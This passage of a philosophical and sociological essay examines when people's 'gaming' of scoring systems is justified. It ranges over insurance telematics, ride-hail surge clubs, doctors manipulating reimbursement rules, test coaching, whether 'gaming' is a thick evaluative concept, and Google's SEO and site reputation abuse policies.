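The main example is a driver whose car insurer sets her premium with a tracking device. She logs into a "Fair Play Insurance Dashboard", which shows her all the data the insurer uses and how much each factor counts. Hard braking makes up 35% of her risk score, night driving (11 p.m. to 5 a.m.) 25%, speeding 20%, driving in high-risk zones 15%, and total mileage 5%. A simulator shows that halving her hard braking would have cut her premium by 15%, and that never driving after 11 p.m. would have cut it by 20%. She also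 sees an alert that the "North Industrial" zone counts against her, that this may be unfair to people who live or work there, and that she can ask for a review.

Much of what the driver might do with this dashboard isn't gaming in the basic sense. She could brake less by leaving more room in front of her, which would make her a safer driver, or by driving through amber lights, which would game the score and make her a more dangerous one. The simulator would show the same saving either way. Van den Boom uses "gaming" for both, since the proposed right covers learning how a system works and adjusting to it. That makes the right easier to defend than its name suggests, because few people would deny a driver the right to brake less. The dashboard would also show a nurse who works nights a 20% saving that would require her to give up her job.

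Van den Boom accepts that the right has limits, and gives the example of people who know that an insurer investigates only claims above a certain amount. If the threshold is €1,000, a driver who knows this and has €400 of damage can claim €950 with little risk. To decide when the right applies, van den Boom asks whether the decision has high stakes, whether the system scores individuals, whether there is a public interest in fairness, and whether the operator's secrecy protects innovation or hides inequality. The answers are the same whether the driver brakes more gently or inflates her claim, because all these questions are about the system. They are therefore better suited to deciding what an insurer should disclose than what a driver may do once she knows it. Van den Boom does add that the right must be balanced against society's interests, and the inflated claim would presumably fail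 on that ground.

### What couriers and drivers think is fair

People being judged often have their own standards of fairness, which they don't make up case by case to suit themselves. Bonini and Treré (2024), in *Algorithms of Resistance*, draw on a 1971 essay by the historian E. P. Thompson about food riots in eighteenth-century England. Thompson argued that the rioters acted on a belief that merchants and millers ought to sell at the customary price, and were not a mob driven only by hunger. They punished sellers who charged whatever the market would bear. Thompson called these beliefs a moral economy. Bonini and Treré argue that platforms and their users have moral economies too. Commercial platforms treat it as fair that users compete alone and that the best performers rise. Many users think it is fair to help each other, and that a fare or a post's audience shouldn't fall below a certain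 level.

One of their examples is the "surge club". Uber drivers at Heathrow Airport use the messaging app Telegram to agree to log out at the same time. Uber's algorithm finds no drivers available and raises the price, while one driver stays online to watch it. When the price reaches a level the group considers fair, that driver signals the others to log back in. In another example, Instagram users form "pods", whose members like and comment on each other's photographs so that more people will see them. Uber and Instagram forbid these practices. But Instagram also sells visibility through sponsored posts, so it doesn't require users to earn every audience. It could reply that sponsored posts are labelled, while likes from a pod look like spontaneous admiration.

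Users can have doubts about a tactic even when the platform doesn't explicitly forbid it. Two Airbnb hosts told Bonini and Treré that they used to delete and repost their listings, partly to get rid of bad reviews. Airbnb had no explicit rule against this, but Bonini and Treré report that most hosts considered it morally ambiguous. A host in Sardinia was more open. He needed an average rating of at least 4.8 to keep his "superhost" status, so he left guests a sheet explaining that the algorithm treats anything below five stars as a bad mark. This may have raised his ratings without improving the flat, but it didn't mislead anyone about the flat, and it corrected a mistake that guests might easily make if they were used to ordinary school marks.

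Bonini and Treré conclude that "gaming is in the eyes of the beholder", and that platforms have far more power than users to get their own label accepted. The evidence for differing standards is good, though it comes from interviews, diaries and online groups rather than a representative sample. But having a moral economy doesn't by itself justify what someone does. Bonini and Treré also describe troll farms in the Middle East, often funded by government-controlled agencies, whose workers must each produce at least 70 tweets and 300 Facebook comments a day against the regime's opponents. The people who run them consider this legitimate too. Bonini and Treré distinguish such well-funded strategies from the short-term tactics of people with little money, time or expertise. This helps explain why a courier's trick bothers people less than a troll farm does, but weakness isn't a justification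 either, because a poor host who hides a complaint about damp misleads the next guest as much as a rich one would.

### Doctors who bend insurers' rules

Medicine has a long-running version of this debate. A doctor who exaggerates to an insurer acts for the patient whose need is in question, sometimes at the patient's request. Wynia's *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (2000) reports the survey in which more than a quarter of doctors called gaming necessary for good care. Halyard's *Study finds that US doctors must deceive insurers to provide quality health* (2000) reports that the researchers mailed questionnaires to 1,124 randomly chosen physicians in 1998 and that 720, or 64%, replied. A press report, *Doctors Say They Deceive Insurers to Help Patients*, says that 39% had used at least one of three tactics "sometimes" or more often in the past year. For the individual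 tactics, Relias Media reports that 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was, 24% had changed an official diagnosis, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms the patient didn't have. The true share could be some way from 39%, because doctors had some reason to understate this even in an anonymous reply, and those who didn't answer may differ from those who did.

Many of these doctors were under pressure. In the same survey, 37% said that patients at least sometimes asked them to deceive an insurer. Relias Media's *Reports From The Field* notes that doctors were more likely to use the tactics if they had received such requests, felt short of time, or had more than a quarter of their patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A later analysis, *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, concludes that doctors manipulate the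 rules in response to these competing pressures, not simply because of their individual values. The pressures make the doctors easier to sympathise with, but an insurer could answer that it is under pressure too.

The ethicist Haavi Morreim had argued against such gaming in 1991. In Morreim's view, it is dishonest, can harm patients and society, and violates both the contract between insurer and patient and the fair distribution of resources. Morreim also considered it usually unnecessary, because doctors have better ways to get patients what they need. One easily overlooked harm is that a false diagnosis stays in the patient's file, where another doctor may act on it years later.

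Tavaglione and Hurst (2012), in *Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients*, reply that gaming can sometimes be a doctor's duty. They appeal to the internal morality of medicine, meaning the obligations that follow from what medicine is for, and argue that the usual objections don't show gaming to be wrong in every case. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), the researchers in Wynia's survey suggested that some of the doctors surveyed may see manipulation as a covert form of advocacy and "even a professional obligation". Tavaglione and Hurst defend gaming only under specific circumstances. If a doctor's duty to her patient could justify any lie to an insurer, it would justify lying to get a patient a slightly nicer room. The facts of each case therefore still matter: how badly the patient needs the care, whether the insurer's refusal is unjust, and whether an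 appeal would arrive in time.

Wynia told American Medical News (2005) that the public was "unperturbed" by the findings, and that many people were glad to have someone on their side. They may have been imagining themselves as the patient. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whose argument appears in *How to Exercise Integrity in Medical Billing*, points out that people tend to underestimate a harm that is spread thinly. If two extra nights in hospital cost $5,000 and the insurer has 100,000 members, each member pays five cents, which hardly feels like a harm. Heath suggests asking whether one would still make the claim if a single person had to pay all of it.

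The test works well against a surgeon who starts an operation at 6:59 a.m. only to bill more, since no patient would think that a good reason to pay extra. Its result is less clear for the two nights. If the patient needs them badly, the doctor could perhaps explain the $5,000 to the member who had to pay it, especially if the member's own policy promised such care. But the member might reasonably ask why the doctor only imagines telling her. She might also say that she chose a cheaper plan because it covered less. A doctor who believes the plan covers too little has a case against the plan, and it isn't obvious that the other members should pay to settle it without knowing.

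False entries differ in how clearly they deceive the insurer. In Medical Economics' *Managed care*, a doctor describes a request for a CT scan that took 45 minutes, until "the clerk said 'headache' would get the CT scan approved", so they settled on that. If the clerk spoke for the insurer, it is hard to say whom the doctor deceived, although "headache" is now in the file. A doctor who invents a symptom the insurer cannot check is more clearly deceiving it. Insurers have to trust doctors about a good deal, and every doctor they catch lying gives them a reason to demand more paperwork from the honest ones. Wynia and his co-authors expected tighter restrictions to lead to more manipulation, in which case each side's response would encourage the other's.

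### Twenty shifts on a Saturday night

An insurance fund can grow if its members pay more, but sometimes places are limited, and one subject's gain is another's loss. Bonini and Treré describe Stefano, a photographer in Livorno who started delivering food for Deliveroo after losing work in the pandemic. One Saturday he forgot to cancel a shift that clashed with the opening of his new studio. The app then seemed to offer him only quiet hours, and other couriers told him that his reliability had apparently fallen from 100% to 98%. A member of the couriers' WhatsApp group taught him tricks for cancelling without losing points. None of the couriers had seen the algorithm, so their account of it was partly guesswork.

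Stefano has an understandable complaint, because weeks of poor shifts are a heavy penalty for one lapse. But suppose 30 couriers want 20 Saturday shifts, and Deliveroo gives them to the couriers with the best reliability. If Stefano uses a trick to keep his 100%, another courier misses out. She may need the money as much as he does, and she may have worked every shift she booked. Stefano's autonomy gives her no reason to accept this. He could say that the penalty was unfair and the trick only put him back where he should have been. That is a good argument if he missed one shift, but a poor one if he misses a shift every week.

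It also matters what happens if everyone uses the trick. If all 30 couriers do, they all show 100%, the score no longer helps anyone, and Deliveroo has less idea who will turn up. The trick is useful only while some couriers don't know it. A surge club, by contrast, fails unless most drivers join, and a driver can undermine it by staying online and taking passengers at the higher price while the others wait. And if every critic posts screenshots instead of retweeting, the critics get what they wanted. So "what if everyone did that?" is a serious objection to an individual who wants to get ahead of others in the same position, but a much weaker one to a group whose members all want the same thing.

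People who don't adapt can lose even when nobody takes a place from them directly. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a school that asks applicants for their race to admit a more diverse class, but lets them decline to answer. If enough white applicants decline, to avoid a disadvantage, the school will start treating every blank as "white". A black applicant who left the question blank for privacy then loses the advantage the school wanted to give her, and she may never learn that other applicants' gaming changed how the school interpreted her answer.

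The ability to game is also unequal, since it often takes money, education or free time. Bambauer and Zarsky note that it depends on conscience too. Someone who thinks lying is wrong won't do it, and so bears some of the burden of gaming by those who will. But gaming doesn't always favour the rich. Bambauer and Zarsky mention the biblical rule that farmers must leave dropped crops in the field for the poor to gather. Slack in a system can work in the same way, as when waiters don't report all their tips to the tax office. In the doctors' survey, those with many Medicaid patients were more likely to bend the rules, which may mean that some of the benefit went to people with little money. But the survey covered doctors, so it can't show which patients they helped. A patient who was too shy to ask, or who had a stricter doctor, may have gone home two days early.

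### When the operator sells the tricks

Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, use the term "gaming-the-system-as-a-service" for companies charging people for help to do better in the companies' own systems. FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit score, charges $19.95 for a report based on one credit bureau's data and $59.85 for all three. The report shows how much each factor counts, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. A simulator lets the buyer try out 24 changes, such as applying for a mortgage. In 2020 the dating app Tinder announced a "Concierge" service, at $20 to $50 a month, in which its employees would help users write better profiles. Tinder never launched it in that form, but Sax and Wang think it shows where the industry is heading.

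Sax and Wang define gaming as an attempt to get a better outcome than the system's design intends, a definition that doesn't easily fit something the operator sells. Much of what a borrower would do after reading her report, such as paying bills on time, could also make her a safer borrower. But their objections don't depend on the word "gaming". A company that sells explanations has a reason to keep its system confusing, since nobody would pay to understand a simple one. Selling explanations also gives an advantage to people who can pay. That advantage matters more for mortgages than for video games, and Sax and Wang argue that it matters for dating too, because a partner can share the rent.

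These services also make it harder for companies to claim that they must keep a system secret to stop people from gaming it. A company that will explain its score to anyone with $20 can't easily say that giving everyone the same explanation for free would ruin the score. The autonomy argument gives the service little support either, because a buyer gets some control over her score, but only through the moves the company has chosen to sell her. She has done nothing wrong by paying, especially if a bank has just refused her a mortgage. The company is harder to defend, because it is selling people a way out of a difficulty that it helps to maintain.

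### Self-help, protest and collective action

Couriers who use tricks, drivers who log out together and people who spoil their own data have different things to justify. DeVrio (2024) sorts people's responses to harmful algorithms by how they use power. People can protect themselves within a system, put pressure on those who control it, or build the strength to do either better. Those who protect themselves often get relief soonest, but they tend to accept the system's logic, which limits what they can achieve.

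Someone who adapts only for herself needs a reason that applies to her own case. The woman with the altered résumé has one, and so does a patient who would otherwise go home too ill. Such a reason is strongest when the rule would treat her wrongly, no honest remedy would come in time, and no one with an equal or better claim loses out as a result. She doesn't have to announce what she has done, since a résumé that listed everything she had removed would defeat the purpose. But she can't describe it as a protest. A doctor who quietly changes a diagnosis may help one patient, but the insurer sees a claim that met its rules and has no reason to think the rules are too strict.

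A protest has to communicate something to somebody. A member of the West Virginia insurance programme who secretly strapped her step counter to her dog would have been collecting points, whatever she thought of the Governor. It would have been an argument if a hundred members had brought their dogs to the state capitol wearing the trackers and asked the insurer not to count the steps. A protester can justify this as free speech without showing that she deserved the points, because she isn't keeping them. The same reasoning covers the Twitter users who openly campaigned for screenshots. It only partly covers obfuscation, since a person who hides her searches from everyone may be sensibly protecting herself without communicating anything.

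Groups can also argue that none of their members could bargain alone. Yu, Treré and Bonini interviewed 12 Chinese delivery riders and followed seven private WeChat groups for four months, and found riders using the groups to help each other cope with the apps that rank them. An Uber driver who logs out because he dislikes a fare won't change it, but 50 drivers who log out together may. If the drivers are workers, this looks like a short strike, and they can defend it as one. If they are independent businesses, as Uber has often maintained, it looks more like competitors fixing a price. Either way, the drivers decide among themselves what a fair fare is, and a passenger with a sick child pays it without having had a say. Drivers who earn very little may still be justified in asking her to pay it, but they would have to convince her, or at least people like her, and agreement among the drivers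 won't be enough.

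## Whether "gaming" describes an act or condemns it

Uber could say that drivers who log out together are gaming its prices, and the drivers could reply that they are bargaining for a decent fare. Both sides might agree on who logged out, for how long, and what happened to the price, and still disagree about whether to call it gaming. They may define the word differently. Or "gaming" may express disapproval as well as describe an act, in which case they could be disagreeing about whether the drivers did anything wrong.

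### Three definitions and a test-preparation course

Suppose a student's score on a college entrance test rises from 1150 to 1250 after a six-week course, and the college she wants admits everyone with 1200 or more. The course taught a little algebra, but mostly it covered pacing, when to guess, and the kinds of wrong answer test writers often include. On a mathematics test with no time limit, she would do only slightly better than before.

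Bambauer and Zarsky would call this gaming. They think that crash courses can't make students much better prepared for college, and that students take them because the test can be gamed. Their only citation for this is a New York Times article, "How I Learned to Take the SAT Like a Rich Kid", and a course that spent longer on algebra might well be different. But their definition is neutral, so they aren't criticising her. To criticise her, they would need a further reason, such as a lie or a better applicant who lost a place. Other people don't use the word this way. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that Wikipedia groups "gaming the system" with "abusing the system" and "cheating the system", so a reader who sees "she gamed the test" without their definition will probably take it as a criticism.

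For Miller and colleagues, the answer depends on the target. If the target is knowledge of mathematics, the course was almost entirely gaming. If the target is first-year grades and the college sets timed exams, learning to pace herself may well raise her grades, so the same six weeks count as improvement. A footnote by Bambauer and Zarsky describes an extreme case from *Star Trek*, in which the cadet James Kirk faces a simulated test that nobody can win, reprogrammes the simulator, and receives a commendation for original thinking. If an operator wants people who can reach a goal by any means, skill at gaming is good evidence of that ability. Anyone who has settled on a target can apply Miller and colleagues' definition without making a moral judgement, though whoever chose the target may already have made one, for instance by deciding that the college should care more about grades than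 about mathematics.

Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" to condemn, since they count an adaptation as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and wins the subject something she doesn't deserve. To apply their definition, we have to know whether the student deserved her place. She gamed the test if she wasn't ready for college, but if her school never set timed tests and she was better than her score of 1150 suggested, she corrected an error.

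This definition has the advantage of making clear that the word isn't neutral. But "she gamed the test" then can't explain why what she did was undesirable, because one has to show that it was undesirable before using the word. Cofone and Strandburg do offer independent reasons. They argue that gaming wastes time and effort that people could have spent productively, and that operators then have to screen applicants more carefully or make worse decisions. Six weeks of practice at guessing is a waste in one sense, though the people who wrote a test that rewards guessing seem at least as responsible for it as she is.

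An admissions officer who combined the definitions could show that the course raised the applicant's score without teaching her much. The officer could then treat her as having done something undesirable without asking whether she deserved her place.

### Thick concepts

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something without describing it much, while thick concepts such as "selfish" and "cruel" do both. Not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person has to put herself ahead of others. Williams described thick concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". The facts determine whether an act is selfish, and its selfishness often gives people a reason not to do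 it. "Gaming" seems to work similarly. A student who gets a place by burning a rival's application hasn't gamed anything, even though what she did is worse than gaming.

Philosophers disagree about how the description and the evaluation fit together. Williams and others think they can't be separated, and many people take an influential argument by John McDowell to support this view. McDowell considered an outsider who doesn't understand the attitude behind a word and tries to learn from descriptions alone what it applies to. He thought the outsider would go wrong in new cases, because only someone who understands why people care about those cases can see what they have in common.

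If "gaming" meant only raising a result without raising the target, the word would apply to the test-preparation course, but also to a job applicant who buys a smart suit for an interview. The suit raises the interviewer's opinion without improving the applicant's ability, yet few people would call buying it gaming. Perhaps this is because they see nothing wrong with it, in which case their attitude helps to determine what the word applies to. Or perhaps a longer description could exclude the suit without appealing to their attitude, for example by leaving out anything the operator expects everybody to do.

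Even if attitudes guide how people use the word, its descriptive and evaluative parts might still be separable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that a thick word can mean that something is good or bad because of features of a certain general kind, without specifying which features. "Gaming" might then mean an adaptation that is bad because of how it exploits the gap between proxy and target. An outsider would need to know which exploits people consider bad to use the word as they do, but its meaning would still consist of a description and an evaluation.

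Pekka Väyrynen argues in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the evaluation isn't part of what "lewd" means. Listeners take a speaker who uses the word to disapprove because they know how people generally use it. The disapproval is part of the background to the conversation, and the speaker's main point is usually something else. Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, sets out Väyrynen's two main kinds of evidence. People who see nothing wrong with sexual display avoid calling a show lewd, saying that it isn't, or asking whether it is. If "lewd" simply meant something bad, they should be happy to say that nothing is lewd. It also seems possible to say that a show is in no way bad for being explicit, whether or not it is lewd, which would be odd if badness were part of the word's meaning.

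Other philosophers have replies to both. Brent Kyle's *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* argues that many thick concepts entail evaluations. Kyle notes that "he isn't happy" usually suggests that he is unhappy. Similarly, "she isn't chaste" suggests that she is unchaste, which is reason enough for someone who dislikes the word to avoid the sentence. And "that was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds contradictory. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested reactions to sentences of this kind. One of them explains in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that if speakers only hinted at the evaluation, they should be able to take it back without contradicting themselves. The results agreed with the view that they can't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Väyrynen doesn't treat the evaluation as a hint that speakers can take back, so the experiments count against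 a simpler theory than his. Eklund adds that evidence about words may not settle questions about concepts, since people might have an evaluative concept that none of their words strictly expresses.

"Gaming" seems less closely tied to disapproval than "cruel" is. "She gamed the test, and there was nothing wrong with that" may be provocative, but it doesn't sound like a contradiction. The doctors in Wynia's survey who thought gaming for patients' benefit was generally ethical evidently didn't think that calling an act "gaming" settled whether it was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an act can be ethical on the whole and still bad in one respect, as a justified lie is. Still, it fits Väyrynen's account better than the view that description and evaluation are inseparable.

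### What "that wasn't gaming" can mean

A friend who defends the student by saying "that wasn't gaming" could mean several things. Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, distinguishes ways of disagreeing with a claim that uses a thick word, and his examples apply here. The friend may dispute the facts, because the student spent most of the six weeks on algebra. Or the friend may accept the facts but deny that they amount to gaming, perhaps because the testing company publishes practice papers and expects people to use them. Or the friend may agree that the student learned only tricks and see nothing wrong with it.

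Someone who takes the last position will often be reluctant to answer "no", because a plain "no" sounds like one of the other denials. At a trial in 1895, Oscar Wilde called a certain story "disgusting" and "horrible", but when asked whether it was blasphemous he said, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." Wilde was rejecting blasphemy as a standard for judging stories, so arguing about how irreverent this one was would not have addressed his objection.

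If disapproval is part of what "gaming" means, a friend who sees nothing bad in learning the tricks has to deny that the student gamed the test. The admissions officer may then produce the course timetable to prove that the student did, although the friend never disputed the timetable. If Väyrynen is right, the friend can agree that the student gamed the test and reject only the disapproval that the word usually conveys. The friend has to say so openly, though, because listeners will otherwise assume the friend disapproves. Simply denying that the student gamed the test would also do little to defend the next student who learns only tricks, because the denial suggests that gaming would have been wrong.

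So both theories allow the friend's position and differ mainly about which sentence expresses it. It matters much more to the student whether the college and her friend disagree about what the course taught, what the test is for, or whether learning tricks is acceptable.

### Who applies the label, and whom people believe

Sociologists have studied how people come to be labelled with such words. Howard Becker, in *Outsiders* (1963), argued that deviance results from other people applying rules to someone and "is not a quality of the act the person commits". He cited studies of juvenile delinquency in which boys from middle-class areas were less likely than boys from slums to be taken to the police station, charged or convicted, even when they had broken the same rule. He also retold a case that the anthropologist Malinowski recorded in the Trobriand Islands, in which a young man broke the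 islanders' rules by having an affair with his cousin. People knew and disapproved but did nothing. Then a rival accused him in public, and the young man killed himself.

Something similar may happen with test scores. If a family pays a private tutor $3,000, their friends will probably say that they are preparing their child, but if teenagers share the same tricks in a group chat, somebody may say that they are gaming the test. Bambauer and Zarsky assume that status affects which word people choose, and Becker's evidence makes their assumption more plausible. But he was writing about the police and the courts, so his examples don't show how large the effect is in college admissions.

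Becker distinguished breaking a rule from being labelled as having broken one. He wrote that some people are labelled without having broken a rule, while others break rules and escape notice. The Open University's *Howard Becker and the turn to control* sets this out as a four-cell table, according to whether a person committed the act and whether anyone detected and labelled them. Two of the cells contain mistakes, which would be impossible if the label alone made the act what it was.

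Becker concluded that researchers can't learn what causes deviance by studying only the people who have been caught. Suppose a testing company investigates large score gains only at schools with low average scores. Its list of suspected gamers will include only students from those schools, and a researcher who used the list to find out what sort of student games the test would mostly learn where the company had looked. The Open University notes that people who have been labelled may face extra scrutiny. That scrutiny tends to uncover more of whatever investigators are looking for, which can make the label seem accurate.

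Becker's argument also applies to the choice of target. He thought an organisation's purpose is very often a political question, which factions try to settle in their own favour. At a college, professors might want the test to identify students who will do well in mathematics, while the people who run its finances might want students who won't drop out. If the second group wins, the pacing lessons may count as improvement because of a decision the student knew nothing about.

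In "Whose Side Are We On?" (1967), Becker described a "hierarchy of credibility", in which people assume that those at the top of an organisation know best how things really are. Few readers will accuse a researcher of bias for reporting the testing company's view that coached students are gaming, but many will if the researcher reports the students' view that the test mainly rewards people who can afford coaching. Becker thought that researchers can't avoid looking at things from somebody's side, but he expected them to use methods that could show their own side to be wrong. The hierarchy helps explain why an operator's use of "gaming" so often prevails, but it doesn't show that the operator is mistaken.

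Standpoint theory, which feminist theorists such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1980s, makes the bolder claim that people with less power may be better placed to see some facts. They have to understand the rules that powerful people make as well as their own lives, while powerful people can often manage without knowing much about other people's lives. A student who can't afford the course and watches a friend gain 100 points without learning any mathematics has noticed something about the test that the college may have missed.

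Critics object that having less power doesn't guarantee seeing more. Students disagree, and the one who paid for the course may believe it taught her a lot. The critics also ask how anyone could tell which standpoint gives a better view without a standard independent of any standpoint. The philosopher Louise Antony called a version of this problem the "bias paradox". Later defenders, such as Alison Wylie, reply that the advantage isn't automatic and has to be shown for particular questions.

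In this modest form, standpoint theory is plausible and testable. Deliveroo couriers knew better than anyone outside the company which shifts the app had offered them, but they could only guess why. The theory is therefore a good reason to ask subjects how an evaluation affects them, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of whether they gamed it.

### Does disagreement show that no label is correct?

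People can apply "gaming" correctly even though they apply it differently depending on their standpoint, because a claim can be a fact even when its truth depends on somebody's purpose. Somebody chooses the target, but that choice doesn't settle whether an adaptation raised it.

Someone who says only that the student gamed the test hasn't specified the target. Context often supplies it, but can't when people disagree about what the test is for. Other disagreements are about facts rather than purposes. A father who insists that the course was mostly algebra is mistaken if the timetable shows that it was mostly guessing.

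A more careful relativist could accept all this and deny only that any target is the right one. That claim is harder to rebut, but it needs its own argument. Disagreement about targets doesn't prove it, because people also disagree about questions that have right answers. The claim is also more plausible for a college choosing between mathematics and grades than for the law firm that preferred candidates who grew up playing golf.

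The relativist's conclusion would also be a poor defence for people accused of gaming. If no use of "gaming" is correct, no denial is correct either, so a student whom the college had mistaken for someone else could not correctly say that the accusation was false. Becker's point that people can be labelled by mistake would make no sense.

Having a motive for using the word doesn't show that someone is wrong, either. A testing company would rather blame coached students than admit that its questions reward tricks, and a coaching firm would rather say that it teaches mathematics. Suppose the company examines 200 large score gains, of which 100 come from tricks alone. It says "gaming" in 90 of those cases, but also in 60 of the others, because the word is convenient. It is then right in 90 of the 150 cases where it uses the word, or 60% of the time. An examiner with no stake who recognised the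 same 90 and wrongly added only ten would be right 90% of the time.

The company's motive makes its word much weaker evidence. But even if it called every gain gaming without looking at any, it would still be right about half of them. Someone who discovers the motive should look for other evidence, such as how the students do on a mathematics test with no time limit, rather than assume they are innocent. Operators' warnings about gaming need checking, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, and so does the student's denial, since she could lose a place at college.

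### Doing without the word

A writer could avoid these difficulties by dropping the word "gaming" and reporting only what the person did, what she intended and whom it harmed. Bambauer and Zarsky mention that some writers on sorting people by risk or merit have tried something similar, preferring "separation" to "discrimination" because "discrimination" suggests illegal treatment. Bambauer and Zarsky keep "discrimination" and explain that they mean it neutrally.

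A report on the student might read as follows. Her score rose by 100 points after a six-week course, but her result on an untimed mathematics test rose very little. She took the course to get into college, used only published practice papers and did not lie. The college admits everyone above 1200, so nobody directly lost a place, though it may raise the cutoff next year if many others do the same. A reader could check most of this and would know what the college still had to justify.

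Writing the report this way still requires value judgements, because someone has to decide which effects to measure and what counts as a harm. An operator could report the loss of accuracy in detail and leave out the $800 that the course cost the student. A new term might also not stay neutral for long. If Väyrynen is right that words like "gaming" acquire their disapproval from the way people usually use them, then use mainly by annoyed operators would soon make "unearned score gain" sound like an accusation too.

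Dropping the word would also lose something useful. "Gaming" draws attention to what the test-taker has in common with the parents who bought unread books and the man who strapped his step counter to the dog. They all exploited a gap between proxy and target. An operator that sees this pattern may think of changing the proxy, which it might not do after reading separate reports on books, dogs and guessing. Critics would lose a way to describe operators, too. Laufer and colleagues point out that the people who design an evaluation can game it as well as the people who take it. Critics who say "the college is gaming its own ranking" quickly tell the public what kind of thing has gone wrong, whereas the public might not read a list of effects and intentions.

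Williams thought the loss could go further, because people who use thick concepts can know things by means of them and may lose that knowledge if reflection leads them to give the concepts up. An experienced teacher, for example, may be able to tell which coaching is mere gaming without having a rule for it that she could state. Critics reply that people can keep a concept without using it, or use it without the old attitude. If so, the teacher's knowledge would survive, though she might find it harder to pass on to a new colleague.

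These losses matter in conversation and research, where people can ask what someone means and a rough word does little harm. They matter less when an operator wants to penalise a particular person. If the college wants to withdraw the student's place, it can describe the course, say what the test was meant to measure, and explain what she did wrong. If it can't explain that without calling her conduct gaming, it probably doesn't have a good enough reason.

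## How operators have drawn the line in practice

Operators often penalise gaming without fully explaining their decisions. Search engines demote websites, social networks suspend accounts, and tutoring software flags pupils. If operators mostly apply the label "gaming" to people who raised a score without improving what it was meant to measure, they are using the label to identify a real problem, but if they mostly apply it to whatever costs them money, they are using it to protect their own interests.

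The two often coincide. An insurer that catches the man with the dog gets a better estimate of his health and avoids giving him a discount. Cases are more informative when somebody has measured the target separately, or when an operator changes how it treats an adaptation that has stayed the same.

### Buying links and earning them

In 2011 the New York Times exposed the retailer JC Penney for climbing Google's results with the help of links from many irrelevant pages. Google responded by lowering the company's ranking substantially. Kozlowska (2021) recounts the case in *Rethinking Gaming* while summarising research that Malte Ziewitz published in 2019. Ziewitz did ethnographic fieldwork in the United Kingdom among consultants in search engine optimisation (SEO), whom clients pay to get their sites higher in search results, studying them as they worked.

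In a short essay for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, Ziewitz writes that SEO consultants edit text to bring out certain keywords, restructure whole sites, and get other sites to link to their clients. Forrester Research put American spending on SEO at $2.74 billion in 2014. Search engine operators generally tolerate this work, but they penalise sites that they think have gone too far, or drop them from the results.

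Ziewitz gives an example of where the line falls. A site may pay to build an audience that links to it, but it may not pay for the links. Suppose a bakery spends £3,000 on making and advertising a free online bread course, and 40 people link to it. Those people thought the course worth recommending, so their links are evidence that the page is useful, which is roughly what a search engine is designed to estimate. If the bakery had spent the same £3,000 on buying 40 links, they would show only that it could pay for them.

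Many cases fall between these two. The bakery might send free loaves to food writers, sponsor a village fair that thanks its sponsors with links, or trade links with a flour mill. Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, and whether it matters if the business is small and struggling rather than a large retailer.

Ziewitz argues that search engines leave consultants to work out for themselves where good optimisation ends and manipulation begins, and calls the way they cope with this "ethical work". Consultants lose clients to bolder competitors if they do too little, but a client's site may vanish from the results if they do too much. Ivanova (2025), in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game*, similarly describes SEO specialists as responsible for a site's visibility in a market they find inherently uncertain.

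Search engines have a good reason to keep their rules vague. If Google announced that it would overlook up to ten bought links, spammers would buy ten. But vague rules also leave an operator free to decide cases as it likes. Fieldwork can't show which reason matters more to Google. It also can't show how often Google penalises the wrong sites, because the consultants see only their own clients' results and have an interest in believing that their own methods are legitimate.

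### Coupons on a newspaper's website

A recent dispute provides better evidence because both sides have published their reasons. In March 2024 Google adopted a policy against what it calls "site reputation abuse" and the search industry calls "parasite SEO". Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. Searchers then mistake the lender's content for the respected site's own, and Google's software treats it that way too.

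In the central cases, the label fits the basic definition of gaming well. A newspaper's reputation is a reasonable proxy for the quality of pages its journalists write, but a poor one for that of another company's coupons. Moving the coupons to the newspaper's site raises their ranking without improving them.

The policy is harder to apply when the newspaper is involved with the coupons. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) covers hosts that had licensed the content, part-owned it or cooperated in producing it. After reviewing numerous cases, Google said that no amount of involvement by the host changed the content's "fundamental third-party nature". It added that freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links, which can earn a site commission, don't violate the policy in themselves. A violation requires an attempt to exploit the host's reputation, and Google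 doesn't simply accept a site's account of how it produced the content.

The label therefore depends partly on motive. Two newspapers could publish identical coupons, one because its readers like them and the other for the ranking, and only the second would break the rule. Most publishers presumably have both motives. Google could look at indirect signs, such as whether the coupons appear where regular readers would see them, but a publisher has no obvious way to prove its intentions were good.

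Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, reports a complaint from Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers that one publisher cut ties with its coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy. The publisher brought all the work in-house, but Google penalised it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Google defines third-party content as the work of a separate entity, so if the account is complete, the penalty was a mistake by Google's own definition. Reeves represents publishers and has probably picked a striking case, so although his example shows that such mistakes may happen, it isn't evidence that they are common.

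On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes special duties on dominant platforms. CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content* reports that the Commission had seen signs that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. The Commission wanted to know whether Google was giving publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results. Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson's suspicion that Google had applied the policy to news content in a "non-justified way", reducing the media's revenue and visibility.

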